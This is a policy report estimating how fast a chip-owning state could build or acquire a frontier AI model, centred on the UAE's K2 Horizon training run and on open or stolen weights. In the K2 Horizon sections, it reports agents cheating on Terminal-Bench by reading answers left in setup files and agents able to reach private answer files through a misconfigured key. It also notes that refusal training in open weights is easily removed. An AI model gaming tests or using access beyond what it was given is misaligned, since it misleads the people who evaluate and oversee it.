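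The owner of 35,000 GB300s has about a twentieth of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Based on the middle column of the table, it would still be six to nine months behind the leaders after acquiring everything else, and closer to nine if it couldn't train on the outputs of their models. To narrow the gap, it would need more chips, or better methods than the leaders use.

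## Gulf states and other governments that have chips but no frontier model

The owner of 35,000 GB300s in the earlier examples resembles the two Gulf firms that received US licences for that many chips: G42, a technology group backed by Abu Dhabi, and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has yet produced a model within six months of the frontier.

### Announced, licensed and running chips

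Most of the figures below come from Hancock (2026), *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. The figures for installed chips come from the companies that own the chips.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, including the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE | 600,000 Nvidia chips for Humain and a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk |
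| Licensed in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
| Planned in October 2026 | | About 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, starting in late 2026 |
| Already installed | Microsoft's chips, equal to 21,500 A100s by November 2025 | About 19,000 Groq chips at Dammam, designed to run models, not train them |

The announced plans call for far more chips than the licences cover. If Stargate UAE used about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, as Humain's October plan implies, it could hold about 320,000 chips, nine times as many as G42's licence covers. Humain's 27,000 chips are less than a twentieth of the 600,000 it said it would buy, and the large deployments won't begin until the middle of 2027. Licensed chips may also not have been delivered yet. Microsoft's chips had arrived in the UAE by late 2025, but they were equivalent to only about 7,000 H100s.

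The ceiling may have risen since, because in July 2026 Washington relaxed its export restrictions on the UAE and gave approved organisations more access to Nvidia chips. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down, and members of Congress used the turmoil to press for stricter chip controls. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told Hancock that Nvidia would probably honour its existing Gulf contracts but pay more attention to who ends up using the chips.

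### Who controls them

G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus, but American companies will help run it and use much of it. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus's computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The two governments also agreed to tighten checks on customers. The November licences went to G42 and Humain themselves, giving them more control over those chips, but the Commerce Department attached security and reporting conditions.

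So most of the planned chips would be in the Gulf but not under a Gulf government's control. If one of these governments seized an American-run site, the chips would still work, since Nvidia said in 2025 that it builds no kill switches into them. But the American operator could cancel passwords, delete encryption keys and shut down the management software from abroad. The government's engineers would then have to wipe the machines and start again with free software. They could probably do that, but commissioning the cluster for one large job might take them the same four months as the unprepared owner, or longer without the suppliers' help. Chips that G42 or Humain already ran would be easier to take over, because local staff would know the systems.

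A seizure would also end deliveries. The UAE has licences for tens of thousands of chips and plans for hundreds of thousands, so it would lose far more than it gained. This gives it a strong reason to keep to the terms, but that reason would disappear under an international agreement that stopped deliveries anyway.

The 2026 war with Iran showed that data centres are also vulnerable to attack. In early March, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another strike damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain. A government that had seized a large data centre would have to protect it for the six months or more that a frontier run takes, and everyone would know where it was.

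### What the Gulf has trained

Measured by the size of its training runs, the UAE was closer to the frontier in 2023 than it has been since. That September, the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, which it had trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. The training took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 18% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The institute's next three generations of Falcon were much smaller, with at most 34 billion parameters.

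Other Gulf models were built mainly to work well in Arabic, which doesn't require a frontier-sized training run. G42, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the US chipmaker Cerebras released the first Jais model, with 13 billion parameters, in August 2023. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority made some of its ALLaM models by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Arabic and English text. Humain released a 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM in August 2025.

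The UAE's strongest models now come from the Institute of Foundation Models, which MBZUAI set up in May 2025. That September saw the release of the institute's first reasoning model, K2 Think (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2), which was built on an Alibaba base model. MBZUAI and G42 (2025) said that it outperformed models 20 times its size. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that some of the test questions had been in its training data and that the comparisons were unfair. The institute released its own base model, K2-V2, in late 2025 and a reasoning model built on it in January 2026.

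*K2-V2* (2025) describes a model with 70 billion parameters, all of them active, trained on about 15 trillion tokens including the later stages. Training took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on H200 chips. The team wrote software that restarts the job after a hardware fault or a serious jump in the loss, and it reused that software and the server design for its next project.

### K2 Horizon

The institute released K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026 as a family of six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), followed in November and gives enough detail to calculate the training compute. The table leaves out reinforcement learning and the work the team discarded.

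| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5.6 trillion | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 24 trillion | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 7B | 6.9 billion | 24 trillion | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 32B | 32 billion | 24 trillion | 4.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 36B | 4.7 billion | 24 trillion | 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 375B | 24 billion | 17 trillion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
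| **All six** | | | **9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>** |

The largest model took about 1/200 of the compute used to train Grok 4, and less than K2-V2 took. Nearly three-quarters of the compute for the six models went into the other five. At 35% utilisation, training all six would take about 7.5 million H200-hours, which would cost $19 million at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour. The 35,000 GB300s covered by G42's licence could do the same computation in three and a half days.

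#### When each stage took place

The training logs record how long the runs lasted, and the names of the models that supplied the training data help date the runs. The team added a stage between pretraining and post-training called mid-training, in which the model keeps predicting text but from longer and more carefully chosen documents.

| Stage of the 375B model | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
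| Writing artificial text for pretraining | Much of it came from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025 | August 2025 or later |
| Mid-training | Used coding sessions by Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February 2026 | Ended after February 2026 |
| Reinforcement learning | Began after mid-training; 4.7 days of running time | Between mid-training and the final stage |
| Final training on demonstrations | Used Kimi K3, then newly released; 8.6 days | Between mid-July and early September 2026 |
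| Release | Announcement | 3 September 2026 |

So the team went from its first artificial text to a released model in about a year at most. Post-training ran for only 13.3 days, not counting the gaps when people prepared data, ran trials and waited for chips. The earlier schedules allowed two or three months for post-training, most of which would go to this kind of preparation. The institute saved time by building its reinforcement-learning software during mid-training.

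The institute was 16 months old at the release, but its K2 models belong to a series of open models that MBZUAI researchers and their partners began in 2023. Its progress is therefore better evidence of what a prepared team can do than of what a beginner can.

#### Data from other people's models

About ten trillion of the pretraining tokens were synthetic. Most of the rest came from web crawls and public datasets, including several from Nvidia. The Arabic text came mostly from the dataset assembled for Jais.

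The team first used GPT-OSS-120B to generate 259 million programming tasks. A model asked over and over for a new task tends to repeat itself, so each prompt included a random algorithm, a random piece of real code and random instructions about style and difficulty. To check the variety of its artificial text, the team measured how much it could be compressed, because repetitive text shrinks more. An early version of one dataset shrank far more than ordinary web text, but the final version shrank about as much as web text.

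The team didn't check most of the mathematical solutions or run most of the programs. It argued that a long solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of correct steps, and that throwing it away would reduce variety. The models did well in mathematics, which is consistent with that argument, but the team didn't train an otherwise identical model on checked data, so it's unclear whether checking would have worked better.

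In the final stage, stronger models, mainly Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote tasks and demonstrated how to do them. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, the 375B model solved 37.8% of the tasks after mid-training, 46.1% after reinforcement learning and 70.2% after the final stage. Some of the last gain came from learning to work with the test's software, such as waiting for a slow command instead of repeatedly interrupting it. But the demonstrations still produced about three times as much improvement as the institute's own reinforcement learning, which hadn't included tasks of this kind. Other governments couldn't easily have stopped this distillation, because it drew mostly on open-weight models.

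#### Choosing a recipe

The team borrowed freely from published designs. It copied the depth and width of three of its smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen3, and for its largest model it started from DeepSeek-V3's batch size. It then halved that batch size after trials on small models, in which the smaller batch improved predictions on unseen text at two of three model sizes and slightly worsened them at the third.

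The data mixture was a harder choice. The three candidates differed mainly in their shares of ordinary web text and of mathematics and question-and-answer material. In trials with 1.5 billion parameters, the mixture with the most question-and-answer material averaged 40.5 over 13 tests, and the one with the most web text came last with 36.6. The team also trained 33 smaller models on each mixture, fitted scaling curves and extended them to a model about 20 times larger. The predicted order was the reverse, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mixture and 55.1 for the other, and the team chose the web-heavy one. Nobody trained the alternative at full size, so we don't know whether the prediction was right.

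#### What went wrong

The 375B model's pretraining was unstable throughout. When the loss jumped, the software normally restarted from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back. In 40 cases the run had to go back further, by up to 4,217 steps, or nearly 1% of pretraining. Near step 199,540, the loss jumped at almost the same place in five of the six attempts that got that far. Going back another 3,500 steps got the run past that point, but the instability returned about a thousand steps later, and the software restarted from a single checkpoint more than 40 times before the run went back further.

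The team suspects that it kept the learning rate at its peak for too long. K2-V2's learning rate had fallen gradually, and most of that model's jumps came early. The 375B model also lacked a new layer that four of the smaller models used and that the team credits with steadier training. But the missing layer can't be the whole explanation, since the 7B model had it and still went back 43 times.

Other mistakes were in the practice environments. In an early set of coding sessions, every project was in a folder with the same name, so the model learned to look for that folder. Its success rate fell by 40% when a project was somewhere else. During reinforcement learning, a badly configured access key let the agents read the institute's private files, where they could find the answers to their tasks. The software also worked poorly with more than about 1,000 practice attempts running at once,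 so AI chips sat idle while ordinary processors kept track of the attempts.

A beginner would probably make similar mistakes. The institute's engineers recovered from all of them, which is better evidence of their skill than a run without mistakes would have been.

#### The team and its California office

The report credits about 95 people, 13 of them as core contributors to the software and methods for pretraining. The total is more than the 30 to 50 estimated earlier for copying a model from a year or two ago, and fewer than the 150 to 300 for one near the frontier.

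Many of the institute's staff don't have to live in Abu Dhabi, because it also has offices in Paris and Silicon Valley (MBZUAI, 2026). Hector Liu, who led the K2 Horizon project with the university's president, Eric Xing, runs the Silicon Valley laboratory. According to Middle East AI News, it is in Sunnyvale, a few miles from Nvidia and Google. The UAE can therefore hire experienced Americans without persuading them to move to the Gulf.

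The arrangement works well as long as relations with Washington are good. In a dispute, the US government could forbid people in California to work on the project, and the UAE might lose some of its most experienced staff within days. The institute also rented its practice environments from Amazon's cloud. Counting everyone on the K2 team among the UAE's AI researchers would therefore overstate what the country could do alone.

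### How far behind K2 Horizon is

The next table compares K2 Horizon with two open-weight models, Inkling from Thinking Machines and GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, and with Claude Sonnet 5, which is not one of Anthropic's strongest models. According to the model's download page, IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, the rivals' scores come from the independent tester Artificial Analysis when available and otherwise from IFM's own tests. All scores are percentages.

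| Test | K2 Horizon | Inkling | GLM-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 70.2 | 55.1 | 77.9 | 80.5 |
| Bank customer service (τ³-Banking) | 34.0 | 29.1 | 34.6 | 37.3 |
| Office tasks with software tools (Toolathlon-Verified) | 65.3 | 45.5 | 59.9 | 71.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 87.3 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 91.1 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 32.0 | 31.9 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
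| Research physics (CritPt) | 8.6 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 16.9 |

K2 Horizon usually scores between Inkling and GLM-5.2. It does best on practical tasks, which its demonstrations covered heavily, and worst on difficult science. Its Terminal-Bench score is a little too high. The institute had another model review the 500 successful attempts, and that model flagged 24 as cheating, for instance by reading an answer left in the setup files. Without those, the score is 66.9%.

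According to the Epoch AI index figures in the last section, other companies had reached Inkling's level by about August 2025 and GLM-5.2's by about November. If K2 Horizon's level is between those two, it was roughly 9 to 13 months behind the frontier when it came out.

Independent scores are harder to use. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives the model 31 points on its index, well above the median of 18 for comparable models. LLMBase's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, a page on a site that collects such scores, lists 37.8. The two figures may come from different versions of the index, so neither can safely be compared with the 57 points that Kimi K3 received in July. Both scores indicate that K2 Horizon is a good open-weight model but not a leading one.

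The UAE does much better against a fixed target. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1 answered 71.5% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly. K2 Horizon's 7B model, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 75.6% with about a quarter of R1's training compute. The comparison favors the smaller model, because it learned from text that much larger models wrote and R1 leads on other kinds of knowledge. Still, the UAE has clearly passed R1's level on tests of reasoning.

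### South Korea and Switzerland

Other governments have paid for models too, and their largest training runs are surprisingly similar in size.

| Model | Released | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, UAE | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1/130 |
| Apertus 70B, Switzerland | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1/80 |
| K2-V2, UAE | Late 2025 | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1/80 |
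| K2 Horizon 32B, UAE | September 2026 | 4.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1/110 |
| K2 Horizon 375B, UAE | September 2026 | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1/200 |

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the Apertus model with the national supercomputing centre. They used about 4,000 of the more than 10,000 Nvidia chips in the centre's Alps machine. They wanted a model that anyone could inspect and that respected European law, so they removed text from websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even if the text had been collected before the objection. They also included more than 1,000 languages. Apertus was about as good as Meta's Llama 3, released the year before. It lacked the long reinforcement learning that had made other models better at reasoning, but the Swiss had chosen most of these limits.

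South Korea is trying to get much closer to the leaders. In August 2025 its government chose five teams, offered them chips, data and help with recruitment, and asked for models that reached 95% of the performance of the world's best. It planned to drop the weakest teams along the way, and at the first review in January 2026 it dropped two. One was Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had used a component of Alibaba's Qwen, including its trained weights. The government wanted models that Koreans had trained from scratch.

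The Korean teams have the skill, but each has had few chips by frontier standards. The cluster of 504 B200s that Lablup helped to run for Upstage could do about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilisation, which is close to the compute used to train K2 Horizon's largest model. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies. The government could remove most of one team's shortage by giving it even a tenth of those chips.

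### What explains the gaps

Neither money nor pretraining data is holding the UAE back. Renting the compute for K2 Horizon's training runs would have cost about as much as buying five GB200 racks. Four passes through the K2 Horizon family's 22 trillion pretraining tokens would come to 88 trillion, slightly more than in the example run the size of Grok 4's.

The UAE has access to enough chips for a much larger training run, but the institute doesn't appear to have been able to use them. Its H200 cluster was shared with other work, and G42's new chips are part of a business that rents out computing power. The UAE could have turned away paying customers and given the K2 team 35,000 GB300s for six months, but it preferred to sell the capacity or leave it to American companies as agreed.

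The institute also spent half its compute on a 32-billion-parameter model for people to run on their own servers, which a team that cared only about reaching the frontier wouldn't have done. So far the UAE has mostly used its chips for things other than frontier models, though its leaders say they want them. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, calls open frontier models "essential". The UAE's use of its chips is better evidence of its intentions than what its executives say.

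Skill comes second. The K2 team has shown it can handle training runs of up to 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A run the size of Grok 4's would be 80 times larger, and the team's troubles with the 375B model suggest that it would meet new problems on the way. Meta's failure with Behemoth shows that even a more experienced team can fail when it scales up.

For Saudi Arabia, a shortage of people probably matters more. Humain has published nothing comparable to K2 Horizon, and ALLaM began partly as an adaptation of someone else's model. Humain mainly plans to build data centres and rent them out, so the intent to train a frontier model is missing too. Switzerland mostly lacks that intent, while South Korea mostly lacks chips.

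### How long the UAE would need

Suppose the UAE gave the K2 team 35,000 GB300s and asked for a model with as much training compute as Grok 4. The team has staff, software and data, but no recipe tested near that size, so it would fall between the prepared and the unprepared owner. If it first had to commission a seized cluster, that might take four months, during which it could run small trials on its H200s. Two months of rehearsals on the new cluster, six months for the final run and two for post-training would bring the total to 14 months, compared with 10 for the prepared owner and 21 for the unprepared one. If the cluster already worked, the total might be 11 months.

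These figures assume that the California office keeps helping. If the UAE lost that office, the team would have to replace some of its leaders while preparing its most difficult training run yet, which would delay the run by two or three months at a cautious guess.

The UAE therefore has both chips and a team that can train a strong model from scratch, though with a lot of help from other people's models and some from people in California. It has no frontier model and no experience of a frontier-sized run. When the UAE rented out computing power and adapted foreign models, it had chips but little capability, and that may still be true of Saudi Arabia. An agreement that treated the UAE as a beginner, nearly two years from a frontier model, would overestimate the warning time by seven to ten months.

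The same increasingly applies to other chip owners, because the institute has released nearly everything it used. The release includes 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 collections of code, 380 checkpoints saved during training and the logs of 58 runs, including the jumps in the loss. An unprepared owner aiming for the level of DeepSeek-R1 could use this material to shorten its experiments from six months to perhaps two and its post-training from three months to two. It would then need about 10 months instead of 15, and hiring would take six of those months.

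## Acquiring finished weights instead of training

The schedules above assume that the chip owner trains its own model. It could instead get the weights of a model that somebody else has trained, which would let it skip every stage described so far, because weights are files that software only has to load onto chips.

### Running Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July. It was then only three points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis' index. Moonshot stores most of its 2.8 trillion parameters in 4 bits each:

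*2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 terabytes*

The real files are somewhat larger. Every 32 parameters share an 8-bit scaling factor, which raises the total to 1.49 terabytes. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists several parts that Moonshot left at higher precision, including the attention layers. If those parts have about 50 billion parameters at 16 bits each, they explain the rest. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a cloud company, gives the measured size as 1.561 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary 2-terabyte drive. On a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the transfer time would be:

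*1.561 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes × 8 ÷ 10<sup>10</sup> bits per second ≈ 1,250 seconds, or 21 minutes*

Downloading the weights would take three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. Hyperstack downloaded a full copy to each of four servers at the same time in about 32 minutes.

K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, but the chips have to hold all 2.8 trillion because the router may pick any of the experts. They also need memory for each conversation in progress. In the simplest layout, the software splits every layer evenly among the chips, so the number of chips has to divide evenly into both K3's 96 attention heads and the 7,168 numbers that represent each token, which leaves 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Six of Nvidia's B300 chips have enough memory for the weights, but this layout needs at least eight.

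The figures for the B300, the B200 and AMD's MI355X come from *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models. A Kimi recipe from the same project covers the H200, and Hyperstack tested the H100.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Fewest chips for K3 | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 or AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 8 | 2.3 TB |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 16 | 3.1 TB |
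| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 2.3 TB |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 32 | 2.6 TB |

A model on Hyperstack's 32 H100s was ready for prompts eleven minutes after the software started, although only ordinary Ethernet linked the four servers. Renting the 32 chips cost $64 an hour at the company's cheapest rate, or about $46,000 a month.

A cluster this small can't do much at once. Hyperstack's accepted at most 49 requests at a time. Its listed context limit was K3's full million tokens, but it had memory for only 140,352 tokens across all its conversations. Nvidia's Kimi recipes use 16 GB300s or 32 H200s, and Kimi's launch announcement recommends 64 chips or more. On 16 GB300s, vLLM produced 118 tokens a second for a single user, and 370 when a small extra model predicted the next few tokens for K3 to check.

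### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download K3 under Moonshot's licence, and a state that had broken an international agreement would be unlikely to worry about its terms. How useful the download is depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that on 70 short cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute had found gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects its findings, has newer figures, including one for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. *How far behind are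 open models* compares results on 17 tests, eight of which keep their questions private.

| Measured by | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General capability | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General capability | 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
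| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6–7 months |

The gap on private tests is about four months wider than on public ones, possibly because developers of open-weight models prepare for the public tests or because their training data contains some of the questions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the wider gap on private tests is consistent with this claim. The UK institute also found a wider gap on long attacks than on short tasks, though it considers that comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer simulated networks.

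A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to a gap of eight points on its index. At its recent pace, the best score takes about seven months to rise that much. The lag is shorter because closed models improve in jumps. Two such jumps in the ability to carry out cyberattacks came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When UK AISI / CAISI tested K3 three months later, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

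K3 was still better than GLM-5.2 on both tests, and in one attempt out of ten it finished the whole simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no defenders, so this doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-run company. According to Epoch AI, by late October GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

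### Training open weights further

Anyone who has open weights can also modify them, and several companies sell or give away models made this way. In February 2025 Perplexity, Firebird's first named customer, released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. MBZUAI built K2 Think on an Alibaba model. In March 2026 Cursor confirmed that its coding model Composer 2 had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and an employee said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the final model's compute.

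Cursor's case suggests that serious further training takes a lot of compute. If training K2.5 took about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The owner of 35,000 GB300s could do that in a week at 35% utilisation, or in five weeks at 7%, which is more realistic for reinforcement learning.

Further training also takes far more memory than running the model. Nvidia's figures for a 405-billion-parameter model work out to 18 bytes per parameter. At that rate, K3 would need 50 terabytes, or the memory of 175 GB300s, not counting intermediate results. A small team can avoid needing most of this memory by freezing K3's weights and training a much smaller set of added ones, though that usually changes the model less.

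This kind of training works best on skills the model nearly has. If a model solves a type of task once in 64 tries, a batch of 64 attempts has a 63% chance of including a success to learn from. If it succeeds once in 1,000 tries, the chance is 6%. Expert demonstrations can help when successes are rare, as they did for K2 Horizon's command-line work. But a developer who wanted a larger model, or one that knew much more about a subject missing from the original data, would have to do something close to pretraining.

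Removing a model's safeguards is much easier than adding skills. The UK AISI notes that people with a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They can also run the model where its developer can't monitor them or cut them off. So the limits a developer builds into an open-weight model won't reliably restrain a government that has its own chips.

### Stolen weights, leaked code and copied answers

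The best closed models are worth stealing partly because they are ahead of the open ones. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that developers also keep new models inside the company for months before release. Stealing one of these would put a thief even further ahead of the open models. Lohn adds that when Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, the Chinese government could find out what the model could do only by stealing it.

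RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* sorted protection into five levels, according to the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for an opportunity | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and ordinary insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million |
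| 5 | Top-priority operations by the best state agencies | Up to $1 billion |

A state that has spent $1.9 billion on racks could easily afford an operation at level 4, though building a skilled intelligence service takes time as well as money. According to AI Frontiers, Google said in 2025 that its protection of Gemini 2.5 was in line with level 2. In May of that year Anthropic announced stricter protection for Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, for example, a file the size of K3's would take two weeks to copy, giving defenders time to notice. Anthropic said the new standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

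RAND has since extended its security levels to training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers might already have the basic measures required for the two lowest levels. Meeting the two highest would change how a company works and might need government help. Lohn told Congress's commission in April that many AI developers had little experience of being targeted by sophisticated espionage. California and New York require only incident reports and general security measures, and Lohn wants more specific federal rules.

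Outsiders have already obtained several kinds of material from AI developers:

| Incident | What outsiders got | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, March 2023 | Weights of the first Llama, meant for approved researchers | Run the model |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Internal messages about how it designs models | Learn some of its methods |
| Mistral, January 2024 | Weights of an early model that it had given to a customer | Run the model |
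| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Access to its databases | Read users' chats and some technical records |
| xAI, July 2025 | A key to at least 52 of its models | Use them until xAI cancelled the key |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Source code of its Claude Code tool | Copy the tool, but not the model behind it |

AI Frontiers describes the OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI incidents, and Lohn describes the Anthropic one. In both leaks of weights, the developer had already shared the model outside the company, and neither model was at the frontier. This list is probably incomplete, because a state that stole weights would have reason to hide the theft, and the developer might not notice it, since it would still have its own copy.

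These losses affect a breakout estimate differently. Source code for training or running a model saves engineering time, but its holder still has to find the weights or train a model. Distillation yields only a model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Even if that is true, Moonshot still had to pretrain K3 itself, which only stolen weights would have let it skip.

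### What the holder still lacks

Running a model's weights requires software that performs the same calculations the model was trained with. Writing this software for K3 took considerable work, even with Moonshot's help. Most of K3's attention layers keep a running summary of the text instead of a record of every token, so vLLM's developers had to redesign how their program stores and reuses earlier text. They also wrote new kernels and a program that arranges each request in K3's format. The software was ready when the weights came out because Moonshot had worked with the developers beforehand.

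A thief would not have that help. If a stolen model had an unusual design and came without its code, engineers would have to work out the design from the names and shapes of the weights and from published research. A mistake might only make the model slightly worse, which would be hard to notice without a working copy for comparison. A skilled team might need weeks, or a few months for a very unfamiliar design. This is a guess, because nobody has published an account of doing it with a frontier model.

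The holder also needs to know how to use the model. For example, K3's answers may become very unstable unless its input includes all its earlier reasoning at every turn, according to Kimi's announcement. K3 may also make unexpected decisions for the user when an instruction is unclear. Moonshot tells its users about these problems, but a thief would have to discover similar ones in a stolen model.

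Agents also need surrounding tools to run commands, edit files and keep track of long tasks. These tools seem easier to replace. On one software engineering test, K3 scored 67.5% with Moonshot's own coding tool and 67.3% with a simple public one, according to Kimi's model card. On Moonshot's internal coding test, it did slightly better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with Moonshot's tool. A model trained to depend on private tools might lose more performance without them.

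Weights also get out of date. A developer keeps improving its models, while a thief has only the version it stole until it can steal another. Users of open weights depend on developers continuing to release them, and an agreement could end those releases. Whoever holds the weights can add recent facts by letting the model search documents, but the model will still fall behind if closed models keep improving.

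A team can't learn how to train a successor from the weights alone. The weights reveal the model's size and architecture, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that they can also reveal some of the innovations behind it. They don't show how the developer filtered the data, which practice tasks it used, when it changed the learning rate or which experiments failed. They also don't include the optimiser state, which a team would need to resume the original run smoothly.

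### Using a model to build the next one

RAND's researchers consider training methods harder to protect than weights and warn that stolen methods could save a rival years of work. Weights can be used immediately, but an organisation that can train models gets more use from methods. The UAE has a capable team and licences for 35,000 chips, so it might gain more in the long run from a frontier laboratory's training methods than from one of its models.

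That division is less sharp for a model that can do some of the research itself. Moonshot tested K3 on PostTrainBench, the ten-hour post-training test for agents:

| Agent | Average score of the models it trained |
|---|---|
| Best agent in March 2026 | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 34.6% |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 36.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 41.4% |
| The developers' own post-trained versions | 51% |

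Moonshot ran the three July tests itself, on slower chips than the official tests used. The results still suggest that by July, anyone with eight B300s could have an agent that post-trained small models better than the best agent had four months earlier. K3 also wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and used it to train a small language model. These skills could help an isolated country with the engineering for its own training run.

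However, a model can't pass on everything its developers know, and its judgement on large runs is still unproven. It also can't do the final training run's arithmetic faster than the chips allow. The estimate that agents could shorten the unprepared owner's schedule from 21 months to 17 was already based on a model about this good. A stolen frontier model half a year ahead might handle tasks about three times as long and save a month or two more, but the final run would still take six of the remaining months. The model would help much more if it could find ways to shorten that run.

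### How weights change a breakout estimate

Training time no longer matters for any level of capability that an open-weight model has already reached. The unprepared owner would take 10 to 15 months to train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 but can download R1 in minutes. The table assumes that the owner already has 35,000 working GB300s.

| What the owner wants | How it gets it | Time |
|---|---|---|
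| The best open-weight model | Download | A day or two |
| An open-weight model with better skills in one field | Download and further training | Roughly one to four months |
| The best closed model | Theft | However long the theft takes, then days to a few months |
| Its own model, with as much training compute as Grok 4 | Training | 10 to 21 months |

The owner can run models without most of the commissioning described earlier. Each copy of K3 can run on its own group of 8 to 64 chips, so a failed chip stops only that copy. A cluster that the owner has been renting out to many small customers would therefore be sufficient.

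An agreement meant to keep permitted models two or three years away from a dangerous one would therefore have to account for the weights already in circulation. Governments could order companies to destroy closed weights, but they could never be sure of finding every copy of a model that people had been downloading for months. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will be available to download about half a year later, unless governments stop the release of new weights first. Open-weight models lag further behind on private tests, which suggests governments might have a few more months.

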